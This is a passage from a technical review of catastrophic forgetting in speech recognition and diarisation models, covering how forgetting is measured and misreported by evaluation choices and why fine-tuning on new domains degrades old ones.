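| Geometric mean | 10.1 | 11.3 | +12% |

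The arithmetic mean improves because the dinner-party WER fell by 23.4 points. The geometric mean worsens because it reflects relative changes, and the error rate rose by about half on both sets of audiobooks. Neither mean is the right summary for every operator. In a geometric mean, a rise from 2% to 4% cancels a fall from 70% to 35%, though the rise adds two errors per hundred words and the fall removes 35.

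A geometric mean can also hide forgetting. The OWSM model above got worse on all three old languages, yet the geometric mean of its error rates fell from 11.9% to 7.4%, a much larger apparent improvement than the arithmetic mean shows. Errors on the two new sets shrank about fivefold and sevenfold, and such large proportional drops lower a geometric mean sharply.

Publishing a score for each domain, and setting a limit for each, prevents a gain in one domain from offsetting a loss in another. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* sets separate word error rate (WER) ceilings for four kinds of Greek speech (clean reading, informal conversation, business meetings and noisy surroundings) and three kinds of English.

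### The order of the updates

Plantinga and colleagues also trained the same 121-million-parameter recogniser on three data sets in sequence, in two orders. Both began with earnings calls. One then used the interviews followed by the dinner parties, and the other reversed those two.

| Test recordings | Dinner parties last: WER (%) | Interviews last: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | 4.07 | 3.57 |
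| Interviews | 19.7 | 16.4 |
| Dinner parties | 46.3 | 44.1 |
| Audiobooks, cleaner | 3.48 | 3.09 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 7.70 | 6.85 |
| Geometric mean | 10.0 | 8.86 |

Fine-tuning on the dinner parties last gave worse results on all five tests, including the dinner-party test. A researcher who tried only that order would conclude that sequential fine-tuning had barely changed the geometric mean from the untouched model's 10.1%. The other order reduced it by about an eighth.

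Task order can also affect the comparison between methods. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues averaged their training results over three orders of the MoDiCoL tasks. For replay with a small store of old recordings, forgetting measured by backward transfer averaged 12.89 points with a standard deviation of 14.99, so the score from any single order is weak evidence about the method. With a store twice as large, the average was 1.78 points and the standard deviation was 0.93.

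A model's forgetting score can vary with the order in which it learns new domains. Three domains have six possible orders, but ten have more than three million, so testing every order quickly becomes impractical. A careful evaluator tests several orders, reports the mean and spread of the scores, and identifies the worst order. The worst result helps operators prepare, because they often can't control the order in which the business adds new regions or devices.

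### Stand-ins for unknown pretraining data

When a model's training data are unknown, evaluators often use the LibriSpeech audiobooks as a stand-in for the old domains. Plantinga and colleagues did this for Whisper, while noting that it had probably never trained on them. Whisper's word error rate on the audiobooks rose after fine-tuning on earnings calls, so it had lost some general ability to transcribe read English. The rise does not measure how much the model lost on the far more varied audio it was trained on.

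Forgetting can differ greatly between domains. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme tested OWSM on seven old domains after adapting it to Netherlands Dutch with a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that does nothing to prevent forgetting. WER rose by 38.1% of its earlier value on English, 34.0% on recorded TED talks, 46.0% on Spanish, 51.7% on Swedish, 56.3% on Italian, 60.5% on Russian and 134.5% on German, the language closest to Dutch in the test. Testing on only the two English sets would have missed the larger increases in the other languages.

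A test set that stands in for all the old domains can be even less representative if the method being tested used recordings from the same domain to protect the model. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme's method, CGaLore, uses some old speech to estimate which parameter changes would do harm. When they gave it only English speech, the increase in errors on English shrank to 9.7%, but errors still rose by 40.7% on German and 28.9% on Swedish. Testing only on English would therefore greatly overstate how well the method protects the model. Test sets from domains that the method did not use, especially those most similar to the new one, give a fairer result.

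*Navigating the Reality Gap* (2025) adapted a recogniser to clinical speech over the telephone and checked for forgetting on two general-speech benchmarks. Replay reduced forgetting by 54% compared with unprotected updating, and the effect was consistent across both benchmarks and three runs with different random seeds. Agreement between two benchmarks is better evidence than a single score, but the OWSM results show that scores on similar benchmarks can agree even when performance has dropped elsewhere.

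A forgetting score can also overstate how much ability a model has lost. If the undisclosed training data included the test recordings, the released model scores better on them than on fresh speech of the same kind. An update may then erase memorised transcripts without much harm to general ability. Test recordings made after the model's release avoid this, because the model can't have trained on them.

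### One total, opposite changes

A total error rate can stay nearly constant while one kind of error falls and another rises. The clearest case comes from speaker diarisation, which marks when each person in a recording speaks and gives each one a label, such as "speaker 1". It does not transcribe words or identify speakers by name.

The usual score is the diarisation error rate (DER):

DER = (missed speech + false alarm + speaker confusion) / total speaking time

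All the quantities are measured as durations. Missed speech is speech the system did not mark, false alarm is time the system marked as speech when nobody was speaking, and confusion is speech it assigned to the wrong speaker. When two people talk at once, both speakers' time counts. Before scoring, software matches the system's labels to the real speakers in the way that gives the least error.

Yu, Liu and Qian (2026), in *When Forgetting Looks Like Improvement*, fine-tuned a released streaming diarisation model on 7.5 hours of two-person conversation. The model has 117 million parameters and labels speech as it arrives, with a delay of about a second. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original on held-out conversations of the same kind and on five other collections. Lowering a model's threshold for marking speech makes it miss less speech but raise more false alarms, so they adjusted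 the thresholds until both models had nearly the same false alarm rate, about 2.6%. This adjustment used the correct labels for each test collection, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but impossible in ordinary use.

| Test collection | Missed speech (%) | Speaker confusion (%) | Total DER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCSG, the training domain | 12.37 → 4.95 | 0.59 → 0.25 | 15.57 → 7.82 |
| PriMock57, mock medical consultations | 15.87 → 5.46 | 0.68 → 0.34 | 19.15 → 8.42 |
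| EasyCom, conversations in noise | 32.80 → 30.09 | 7.34 → 10.86 | 42.60 → 43.39 |
| AMI, group meetings | 24.90 → 22.87 | 7.75 → 21.46 | 35.23 → 46.82 |
| MSDWild, varied everyday recordings | 17.20 → 22.72 | 1.88 → 1.25 | 21.72 → 26.71 |
| AliMeeting, two-speaker meetings | 3.11 → 6.51 | 0.12 → 0.11 | 5.90 → 9.25 |

On EasyCom, total error rose by 0.79 points, with a 95% interval of −1.53 to +3.39, so the total alone gives no clear sign of forgetting. But confusion rose by 3.52 points, with an interval of 2.62 to 4.47. The fine-tuned model detected more of the speech but assigned more of it to the wrong person. On the AMI meetings, missed speech also fell, but confusion rose from 7.75% to 21.46% and total error rose by more than 11 points.

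Confusion combines two failures. Yu and colleagues rescored the same output, matching labels to speakers afresh in every 30-second window instead of once for the whole recording. On AMI, rescoring removed 12.12 of the 13.71 points of added confusion. The fine-tuned model could still tell speakers apart over half a minute, but it did not keep the same label for the same person through a long meeting. On EasyCom, rescoring removed only 1.36 of the 3.52 points, so most of the added confusion occurred even within short stretches. The two failures need different fixes, and the total error rate does not distinguish them.

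Part of the apparent forgetting on two other collections, MSDWild and AliMeeting, came from the way annotators had marked pauses. When a speaker pauses briefly, one annotator may mark a single stretch of speech and another may mark two. Yu and colleagues merged short gaps within each speaker's turns in the reference labels and adjusted the thresholds again, leaving both models unchanged. The fine-tuned model went from 4.99 points worse than the original to 2.4 points better on MSDWild, and from 3.35 points worse to 2.23 better on AliMeeting. The results for the training domain and PriMock57 did not change.

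Pause marking does not explain the whole loss. When Yu and colleagues retrained the model on labels they had reconstructed with a different pause convention, it was still 1.18 points worse than the original on AliMeeting. But their check shows that a model can learn the labelling conventions of its new domain and then lose points on the old one for a difference in style.

Replay, which mixed recordings from AMI, AliMeeting and MSDWild into the training, brought confusion on AMI back down to 8.58%. Total DER there was 29.10%, better than the original model's. On EasyCom, total DER was also below the original's, at 39.87%, but confusion was still 1.22 points higher than before fine-tuning. On PriMock57, replay cancelled the whole benefit of fine-tuning, and DER rose from 8.42% back to 19.40%. An evaluation without PriMock57 would have shown almost no downside to replay.

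WER also adds different types of error together, so the same thing can happen if an update reduces deletions but adds insertions. Reporting substitutions, deletions and insertions separately for each domain would show it. Differences in spelling and number format can mislead in the same way as differences in pause marking. Plantinga and colleagues convert "$5" to "five dollars" and remove hesitations such as "um" before scoring their CTC model. Without steps like these, a recogniser that had learned the new domain's way of writing numbers could appear to have forgotten how to recognise them.

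### Shared speakers and sentences

A test set that shares speakers or sentences with the training data makes a fine-tuned model look better than it is. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan measured both effects in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026), using recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. Many speakers in the collection read the same prompts, so a new speaker's recording can contain a sentence from the training data.

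They fine-tuned a public recogniser with 1.1 billion parameters and held back some recordings of 300 training speakers. Adding 124 speakers who were not in its training data gave four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar material. The table shows the character error rate (CER) before and after fine-tuning.

| Speaker | Sentence | CER before (%) | CER after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | In training | 13.87 | 1.45 |
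| In training | New | 9.32 | 5.02 |
| New | In training | 16.18 | 2.58 |
| New | New | 9.89 | 6.42 |

For new speakers, fine-tuning removed 84% of the character errors on sentences from the training data but only 35% on new sentences. The original model did worse on the training sentences, so they were not easier to begin with. Whether a sentence was in the training data also made a larger difference than whether the speaker was. The lowest error, 0.75%, was on sentences that the same person had already recorded for training.

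The groups also differed in other ways. Familiar prompts were often short commands, and when Nguyen and colleagues compared recordings of similar length, the gap narrowed to 4.89% against 8.32%, which is still large. More than three quarters of the recordings of new speakers were of familiar sentences, so a single average over that set would mostly measure performance on familiar material.

This kind of overlap can make a model appear to learn more and forget more than it does. The error measured straight after learning is lower because the model has memorised some of the test sentences. If later training overwrites those sentences, backward transfer counts the loss as forgetting, although the model may transcribe new sentences in that domain nearly as well as before. Removing every test sentence and speaker from the training data prevents this. If the collection is too small for that, the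 next best option is to report the four groups separately.

### Drops between tests

Evaluators usually test a model at the end of each task, so they miss any drop in accuracy that is reversed before then. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply as soon as a new task began and then partly or fully recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

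Accuracy on old tasks can drop early in training on a new task even with replay, which should protect them. At the start of the new task, the model still fits the stored old examples well, so their gradient is close to zero and the new data almost entirely determines the first parameter updates. These updates damage performance on the old tasks, the gradient from the stored examples grows, and the model relearns the old tasks. Accuracy measured at the end of the new task therefore reflects relearning as well as retention.

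De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on images of handwritten digits, rotating them further for each new task. With rotations of 80 degrees between tasks instead of 10, final average accuracy was only 6.6 points lower, but the lowest accuracy on old tasks during training was 69.2% instead of 94.3%. In another experiment, the network saw each digit image only once, as it would in a data stream. The standard forgetting score was about 5%, but accuracy on old tasks had dropped by nearly 40% within ten training steps.

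They also trained a small network to recognise single spoken words, two words at a time, with 100 stored examples per word. Accuracy on the earlier words dropped after every change of task. This shows the effect in speech audio too, but a classifier that picks one word from a short list is much simpler than a recogniser that transcribes whole sentences, so the drop in a model such as Whisper could be much larger or smaller.

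Keeping all the old data does not remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found severe drops in performance when a network trained jointly on every task so far. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also found drops in programs that learn by trial and error to balance a pole. Even with full access to earlier tasks, each of their four training algorithms showed a sharp drop after at least one change of task. According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), other researchers have seen a similar pattern in the continued pretraining of large language models, and even when successive tasks come from the same distribution.

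Temporary drops in accuracy don't matter if a model is trained offline and only the final version is released, but they do if a recogniser learns while people are using it, because users get worse transcripts during the drop. For models that learn in use, De Lange and colleagues propose recording the lowest accuracy on each old task since the model learned it. The equivalent for speech recognition is the highest WER on each old domain since the model learned it.

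Testing after every training step takes a lot of computation, but a fixed sample can replace the full test set. With 1,000 digit images per task, De Lange and colleagues measured an average lowest accuracy of 73.0%, close to the 72.3% on the full set. With 100 images it was 69.4%, because the minimum of many noisy scores tends to be too low. Accuracy drops soon after the task changes, so evaluators can also test less often later in each task. Pusch and colleagues tested every 15 steps at first and every 250 afterwards.

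### Chance and tuning

Small differences between forgetting scores may be due to chance. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme check theirs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two models' error counts on each test utterance and ranks the non-zero differences by size. If the models are equally good, the ranks of the differences favouring each model should add up to about the same total, so a large imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance.

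Average WER and the Wilcoxon test can disagree because they measure different things. Average WER gives each domain equal weight, whereas the Wilcoxon test depends on how many utterances changed and how those changes rank. In the replay experiment on audiobooks, accents and microphones, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme compared their own method with two standard ones that also stored 20 old utterances. Their method had an average WER of 7.70%, and both of the others had 7.82%. The difference was significant at the 0.1% level against one but not significant even at the 5% level against the other.

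Another common choice, the matched-pair sentence-segment word error (MAPSSWE) test, adds up errors over all segments, so long utterances count for more. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026) used it alongside a Wilcoxon test on the WER of each utterance, which gives a two-word reply the same weight as a long sentence. The Wilcoxon test consistently gave more significant results. For one recogniser on telephone calls, the result was significant at the 0.1% level by Wilcoxon but only at the 5% level by MAPSSWE. An evaluator should name the test and preferably choose it before seeing the results.

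Both tests can understate the uncertainty when many utterances come from the same few people, because one speaker's recordings tend to be easy or hard together. Nguyen and colleagues instead drew new random samples of speakers 2,000 times and recalculated the error each time. For the four speakers who had had a stroke, the CER was 8.56%, with a 95% interval from 3.00% to 17.21% despite 508 recordings. This method still doesn't account for random variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by training the model several times.

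Tuning can distort a comparison more than chance does. When Plantinga and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on the interviews with African American speakers, they multiplied the learning rate by a constant factor at each layer down the encoder, and they tried three values of that factor.

| Factor | Interviews: WER (%) | Audiobooks, cleaner: WER (%) | Audiobooks, harder: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 18.8 | 3.35 | 7.55 |
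| 1.0 (equal rates) | 14.4 | 5.86 | 11.8 |
| 0.9 | 12.4 | 3.82 | 9.01 |
| 0.8 | 13.2 | 3.32 | 8.31 |

An operator who has recordings only from the new domain would choose 0.9, which gives the lowest WER on the interviews. A researcher who can also test on audiobooks might choose 0.8, accept a WER 0.8 points higher on the interviews, and report no forgetting on the cleaner audiobooks. That result depends on old-domain data that the operator may not have.

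Researchers commonly try many hyperparameter settings on a whole sequence of tasks, pick the best and report its score on the same sequence. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) examined how much this inflates published results by choosing settings on one image data set and applying them to a sequence with the same structure but different images. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods did not reach their published performance, and the most recent ones tended to fall furthest short.

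In *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024) found that tuning on the first task alone worked about as well on standard image benchmarks as tuning on the whole sequence, which is unrealistic in practice. With ten tasks and 30 candidate settings, tuning on the first task takes about 40 training runs, compared with about 300 for the whole sequence. This result is compatible with Cha and Cho's, because Lee and colleagues tuned and tested on the same data set, while Cha and Cho tested on a different one. Neither result necessarily carries over to speech, where domains differ in more ways than the classes of one image collection.

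Vander Eeckt and Van hamme follow a procedure close to Lee and colleagues' in their replay study. They used the validation sets of the first update to choose the weight of the replayed recordings, and kept that weight for all later updates. An operator could do the same if some old recordings were still available at the first update. An operator who downloaded the model may not have them, and would have to use public recordings instead.

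Repeated tuning also makes a test set's scores less reliable, because each choice based on them fits the model a little more closely to those recordings. Nguyen and colleagues set pass or fail rules in advance and applied them to speakers outside the 41 they used to choose between models, which stopped them from adopting changes that suited only one group. Of their entries trained without those 41 speakers, the best had a CER of 6.09% on them and 7.87% on the challenge's hidden test set.

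## Why training on a new domain damages performance on old ones

The model uses the same parameters for the old and new domains, so every update for the new domain also changes the loss on the old one. Two approximations from calculus describe this change, one for a single training step and the other for a model that has already converged on the old domain.

### A single training step

Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new domain and g_old the gradient on the old domain, both at the current parameters. A training step moves the parameters by −η · g_new, where η is the step size. The old loss then changes by about

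change in old loss ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

The product in brackets multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_old = (2, −1) and g_new = (1, 3). The product is 2 − 3 = −1, so an update with a step size of 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.01. The change in the first parameter lowers the old loss by about 0.02, but the change in the second raises it by about 0.03.

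The product is negative when the two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* describes methods for preventing forgetting that check this angle before each step. If it is larger than 90 degrees, they replace the new gradient with the closest one at 90 degrees to g_old, which should leave the old loss roughly unchanged. The check needs some old recordings to calculate g_old.

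### A model that has settled on the old domain

Developers usually train a model until its loss stops falling. At that point g_old is close to zero, so the formula above predicts almost no damage from the next step. The damage comes instead from the curvature of the old loss, which is how quickly the loss steepens as the parameters move away:

change in old loss ≈ ½ · Δᵀ H Δ

Here Δ is the total change in the parameters and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. *PLATE* (2026), which proposes add-on modules for continual learning, notes that this term dominates forgetting when the model is well trained and the update is small.

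*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) splits the same quantity into factors:

change in old loss ≈ ½ · α · |Δ|² · c

|Δ|² is the squared distance the parameters moved, and c is the average curvature of the old loss over all directions. α is the curvature along the actual update divided by that average. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage. If α is far below 1, the parameters can move a long way at little cost to the old domain.

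### The calculation with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and these losses:

- Old loss: ½(10a² + 0.1b²)
- New loss: ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²)

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its loss on the old domain is lowest at (0, 0), where training on the new domain starts, and its loss on the new domain is lowest at (1, 1). The old-domain loss curves 100 times more sharply along a than along b.

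| Parameters (a, b) | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), before the update | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), full adaptation | 5.05 | 0 |
| (0, 1), only b moves | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| (0.09, 0.91), joint training | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Full adaptation raises the old loss from 0 to 5.05, and nearly all of the increase comes from changing a. Moving only b halves the new loss and raises the old loss by just 0.05. In the second formula, the average curvature c is 5.05, and α is 1 for the move to (1, 1) but only 0.02 for the move along b. Averaging the parameters from before and after the update would give the midpoint, where each loss is a quarter of its worst value. Joint training moves b almost all the way and barely changes a.

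In this example, fine-tuning on the new loss alone moves a and b equally, along a straight line to (1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the first step reaches (0.1, 0.1) and raises the old loss to 0.05. At that point g_old has changed from zero to (1, 0.01), while g_new is (−0.9, −0.9), so the gradients conflict and the second step raises the old loss to 0.18. The first tenth of the distance removes 19% of the new loss and causes 1% of the eventual increase in the old loss, while the last tenth removes 1% of the new loss and causes 19% of the increase.

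### How far the curvature explanation holds

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) argues that, for neural networks in general, an update of a given size causes less forgetting when the old loss has less curvature. The argument relies on the approximation above, which describes the old loss only near the starting point. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the resulting bound on forgetting is uninformative when the parameters move far from that point, but its experiments still found a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting in networks where the approximation fails.

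How much a model forgets depends on the new task as well as on the curvature of the old loss. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) kept the first task fixed and varied the second, and the amount of forgetting differed significantly. The size of the first gradient on the new task, measured by its largest entry, correlated strongly with later forgetting. This fits the formula, since a larger gradient moves the parameters further.

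Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Inverse-Hessian Regularization for Continual Learning in ASR*, tested how much the direction of a weight update matters in a speech recogniser. They fine-tuned a model from American English to the English of England, then applied the resulting update either unchanged or after shrinking its components in directions where the loss on American English was steep. In the second case, they also rescaled each layer's update to its original length. They estimated the curvature separately for each layer because a full Hessian for the model's 46.7 million parameters would have more than two thousand trillion entries.

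They then lengthened both updates by the same factors. With the original update, WER worsened rapidly once the factor reached 2, most of all on American English. With the corrected update, WER began to rise only after 2.5 and was still fairly stable at 5. The two updates were the same length, so the difference came from their direction.

### Shared features and missing labels

The features a recogniser's encoder produces reflect the words, the speaker's voice and the room together. Xiao and colleagues, in *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio*, contrast speech with text, which is already divided into symbols. Speech is a continuous wave, so a model has to infer where sounds and words begin and end, using features that also vary with accent, emotion and microphone. In their example, adapting a model to recognise emotion can distort the features it uses to tell speech sounds apart.

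Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analysed shared features in a small mathematical model. Each feature is a direction in the network's internal numbers, and later layers use it by measuring how far the numbers extend in that direction. If two tasks use entirely separate features, learning the second does not itself alter the features of the first. Forgetting is worst when both tasks use the same feature but it counts towards opposite answers. Even separate features can fade when they go unused, because weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks parameters slightly at every step.

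Two accents of one language are closer to the worst case for forgetting than to the best, because almost the same sound can stand for different words. For example, a New Zealander's "pen" can sound like an American's "pin". Fine-tuning on New Zealand speech strengthens the link from that sound to "pen", and nothing in the new loss preserves its link to "pin".

A recogniser could keep both readings if it could tell which accent it was receiving, but audio normally arrives without a label. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), in *Using Adapters to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured the effect of the missing label. They gave each of six English accents its own small add-on modules and trained the shared parameters cautiously. With the correct accent label, average WER was 13.45%. Without it, they ran every utterance through all six sets of modules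 and kept the most probable transcript, which gave a slightly lower WER of 13.31%.

With the same procedure on four kinds of Dutch, average WER was 34.64% with labels and 35.72% without them, so the audio alone is usually enough to choose a suitable set of modules. Plain fine-tuning doesn't keep a separate version for the old domain, so it can't make this kind of choice.

### Changed representations or conflicting updates

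Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that forgetting in speech models is fundamentally a change in the shared representation, the whole arrangement of internal features. On this view, a model can keep its benchmark accuracy while speech sounds become harder to separate inside it. They also argue that limiting parameter changes offers weak protection, because a small change in a few parameters can distort features throughout the model. Training only small add-on modules doesn't confine the effect either, since their output passes through the rest of the network.

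The gradient and curvature account describes forgetting as interference between updates. It overlaps with the account based on changes in features, because changing a parameter affects the loss only through the features the network computes. The accounts differ on whether a developer should avoid changing the features or avoid moving the parameters in directions that matter to the old loss.

The available experiments give the interference account more support. On MoDiCoL, keeping new updates at right angles to old gradients reduced forgetting much more than holding the encoder's features close to their old values, although Pekarek Rosin and colleagues caution that they compared the features only as averages over each recording, which could miss local changes. The inverse-Hessian experiment also weakens the claim that limits on parameters cannot work. Without any old recordings, correcting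 each update for curvature changed backward transfer from −3.6 points to −0.1 over five English accents, and from −9.0 to −1.4 over a sequence of different accents and microphones. Xiao and colleagues, whose paper is an argument without experiments of its own, are mainly concerned with much larger models that handle many audio tasks. The question remains open for those models.

Measuring how a model's internal features change during training shows where they change but not whether the change causes forgetting. In the Pacific-language study, Xiao and colleagues compared the features of Whisper's Small model before and after two hours of fine-tuning on each language. For Bislama, an English-based creole, and Nafsan, the changes were mainly in the later encoder layers. For Lelepa, the early encoder layers changed strongly, while the decoder changed little except for a sudden peak in its last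 layer. The researchers scaled each language's curve to its own minimum and maximum, so the curves can't show which language changed the model most.

The claim that an update causes hidden damage is the hardest to test with transcripts, because word error rate (WER) can't detect such damage. Researchers could check whether the updated model still separates speech sounds and speakers as well as before, and whether a model with hidden damage forgets more at its next update.

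### Updating only the encoder

If changes to one part of a recogniser caused most of the forgetting, an operator could freeze that part and train the rest. Takashima, Horiguchi and colleagues (2022) looked for such a part in *Updating Only Encoders Prevents Catastrophic Forgetting of End-to-End ASR Models*. They adapted a 78.4-million-parameter transformer recogniser, trained on the LibriSpeech audiobooks, to the AMI meetings in three stages. Each stage used 18 to 20 hours of recordings, and none reused recordings from earlier stages. In each experiment they updated only certain parts of the network.

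Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters on meetings caused catastrophic forgetting on audiobooks. Updating the encoder's weight matrices produced most of the improvement on meetings, while updating the decoder's matrices did little harm to performance on audiobooks. Updating both sets of matrices together gave the best results on both domains. Updating only the layer that converts the decoder's features into word-piece probabilities caused severe forgetting, even though that layer holds just 3.3% of the parameters.

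Takashima and colleagues repeated the experiment on a transducer, a design in which one network encodes the sound, another tracks the text so far, and a small joint network combines the two. Updating only the encoder gave nearly the same accuracy on meetings as updating the whole model, with little loss on audiobooks. Updating only the joint network caused forgetting and did poorly on meetings. They suggest that the audiobooks had already taught the model enough about English, so it mainly needed to adapt to the sound of the meetings.

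Even with the best selection, the model lost some accuracy on the old domain. When both the encoder and decoder matrices were updated, WER rose from 5.3% after the first stage to 5.9% after the third on the cleaner audiobooks, and from 12.5% to 14.4% on the harder ones. The method did slightly better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that matter for old data, but the word "prevents" in the paper's title is too strong.

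Freezing the decoder helped less in later experiments. In *Rehearsal-Free Online Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2023) trained a recogniser on American English and then on a stream of five other accents, in two orders. The table combines their results with those from the inverse-Hessian study and the Lelepa experiment.

| Change of domain | Rise in old-domain WER, encoder only (points) | Rise in old-domain WER, encoder and decoder (points) |
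|---|---|---|
| Five accents in sequence | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Accents and microphones in sequence | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Stream of accents, first order (American English only) | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Stream of accents, second order (American English only) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Lelepa, with small sets of added parameters (English only) | 15.6 | 5.6 |

Freezing the decoder halved the loss on American English in the first stream but made little difference in the sequences, and with Lelepa it nearly tripled the loss on English. The order of the accents also mattered. In the first stream, the encoder-only model finished with a WER of 21.6% on Indian English, compared with 26.1% for the fully updated model. In the second stream, the WERs were 24.2% and 25.3%, respectively.

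Vander Eeckt and Van hamme had already found that most forgetting within one language occurs in the encoder. In their 2022 study with add-on modules, they also gave each accent its own copy of the encoder and had all accents share one decoder, which they froze after the first accent. Average WER was 13.34%, compared with 13.14% for separate models and 15.25% for one fine-tuned model, so this setup closed 90.3% of the gap between fine-tuning and separate models. On four kinds of Dutch, it closed 84.2%.

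This seems to contradict Takashima and colleagues, who recommend updating the encoder, but one explanation fits both findings. Adapting to a new accent mostly requires changing the encoder, so several encoders can share one frozen decoder. But a single encoder that keeps changing overwrites what it learned earlier, even if the decoder is frozen. Takashima and colleagues adapted their model to three instalments of a single new domain, so they didn't test how well the encoder retained one new accent while learning the next.

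The type of change probably matters too. Meetings differ from novels in wording as well as sound, so the layers that produce text probably need to change more. Common Voice, the collection of read sentences used in the accent experiments, varies mainly in voice and pronunciation. This doesn't explain the results for Lelepa, a language with both new sounds and new words. Updating only the decoder on Lelepa harmed English far less than updating only the encoder, but part of that advantage came from the decoder-only model learning Lelepa less well.

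### The output layer

A study of text models offers a possible reason why such a small output layer caused so much forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained language models further on Korean, computer code or mathematics while freezing selected parameters at their original values, to see how much forgetting each group caused. In five of their settings, freezing the least active parameters of the output layer removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without impairing learning. Freezing parameters with similarly low activity in the input layer made almost no difference.

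The output layer stores one row of parameters for each word piece. At every training position, the loss raises the score of the correct piece and slightly lowers the scores of all the others, so a piece that never occurs in the new data only has its score lowered. The gradients for its row are tiny, but Adam, the standard algorithm for updating parameters, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a small constant. With a steady gradient of 0.0000001 and the usual constant of 0.00000001, the parameter still moves at 91% of the full step size. Rows for absent pieces therefore drift about as fast as rows that training is usefully changing.

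Han and colleagues found that forgetting increased with the share of correct tokens in old-domain text that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For a model with 410 million parameters, that share was 34% after training on mathematics, 56% after code and 63% after Korean, and loss on old text rose by an average of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. When the new data were ordinary English instructions, most of the forgetting came from parts of the network other than the output layer.

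The same mechanism could have affected the speech model, because Takashima and colleagues also used Adam, with a vocabulary of about 5,000 word pieces. Eighteen hours of meetings contain perhaps 165,000 words, and many pieces common in novels would rarely appear in them. Della Libera and colleagues observed that sharing one set of 51,865 pieces among all languages made Whisper more prone to forgetting.

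Direct evidence in speech recognition is limited. In *Continual Learning Optimizations for Auto-regressive Decoder of Multilingual ASR systems*, Kwok, Yip and Chng (2024) trained Whisper Small on Esperanto and froze the embeddings of tokens that Esperanto doesn't use. Freezing them lowered English WER from 15.46% to 14.96%. The gain was small, but the training already included other protections, such as stored English recordings, so there was little forgetting left to remove.

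### Erased or displaced

A model that fails on an old domain may have lost the necessary features, or it may still have them but no longer use them correctly. Masip and colleagues make this distinction precise with a measure of how cleanly a layer represents feature i:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ (φ_i · φ_j)², summed over all features j

φ_i is the direction and strength of feature i. If two features have equal strength and point at right angles, C_i is 1 for each of them. At 60 degrees it falls to 0.8, and if they point the same way it is 0.5, because no later layer can tell them apart. Later layers cannot recover a feature that has lost capacity in this way. If the feature has merely rotated while keeping its capacity, adjusting the layers that read it can restore performance.

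Kwok and colleagues found that Whisper could still transcribe English after learning Esperanto, but often misidentified it as a newly learned language. Whisper begins each transcript with a language marker, which the user can supply or the model can choose. They trained the model on Esperanto with a method that penalises changes to important parameters. Its WER on English was then 15.64% when they supplied the English marker, close to the original 14.57%, but 88.91% when the model chose the marker. The Esperanto marker was new, so the penalty on changing old parameters did not apply to it.

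Plain fine-tuning did more damage. English WER was 90.55% without the marker and 68.99% with it, so the marker recovered only about 22 of the 76 points lost. The English marker itself may have stopped working properly, so the remaining loss doesn't prove that the model had lost its knowledge of English.

Masip and colleagues tried to restore an image classifier's use of old features after it had been trained on five tasks in turn. For each old task, they built a new output layer from the features that had originally mattered most to it. Accuracy recovered on the first task but only marginally on the others, so the features in the layer they examined had probably faded. Features in two earlier layers had grown stronger during the same training, so retraining several of the last layers might have recovered more accuracy. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and their method of identifying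 features is approximate.

Repairing the part of a model where forgetting begins may not reverse the forgetting. Han and colleagues prevented a third to a half of it by freezing the output rows that otherwise drifted during training, but editing the drifted rows after training reversed less than 5%.

The simplest way to find which part of a speech recogniser caused the loss is to swap parts between the original and updated models. An evaluator can transcribe old-domain test recordings using the updated encoder with the original decoder, then the original encoder with the updated decoder. If either combination restores the old accuracy, the part that was replaced caused the loss and the other still works. If neither does, the evaluator can freeze the updated encoder and train a new decoder on old recordings. If accuracy then recovers, the result is harder to interpret, because the training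 may have taught the old domain again. To see how much of the recovery is new learning, the evaluator can repeat the training with an encoder that never learned the old domain.

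## How much is forgotten when accents, noise, topics or languages change

Early experiments moved a model from one well-known English corpus to another. *Continual Learning in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Sadhu and Hermansky, 2020) reported no loss on the original domain after a recogniser was updated with new ones. This is unsurprising, because the method expanded the model for each new domain instead of overwriting it.

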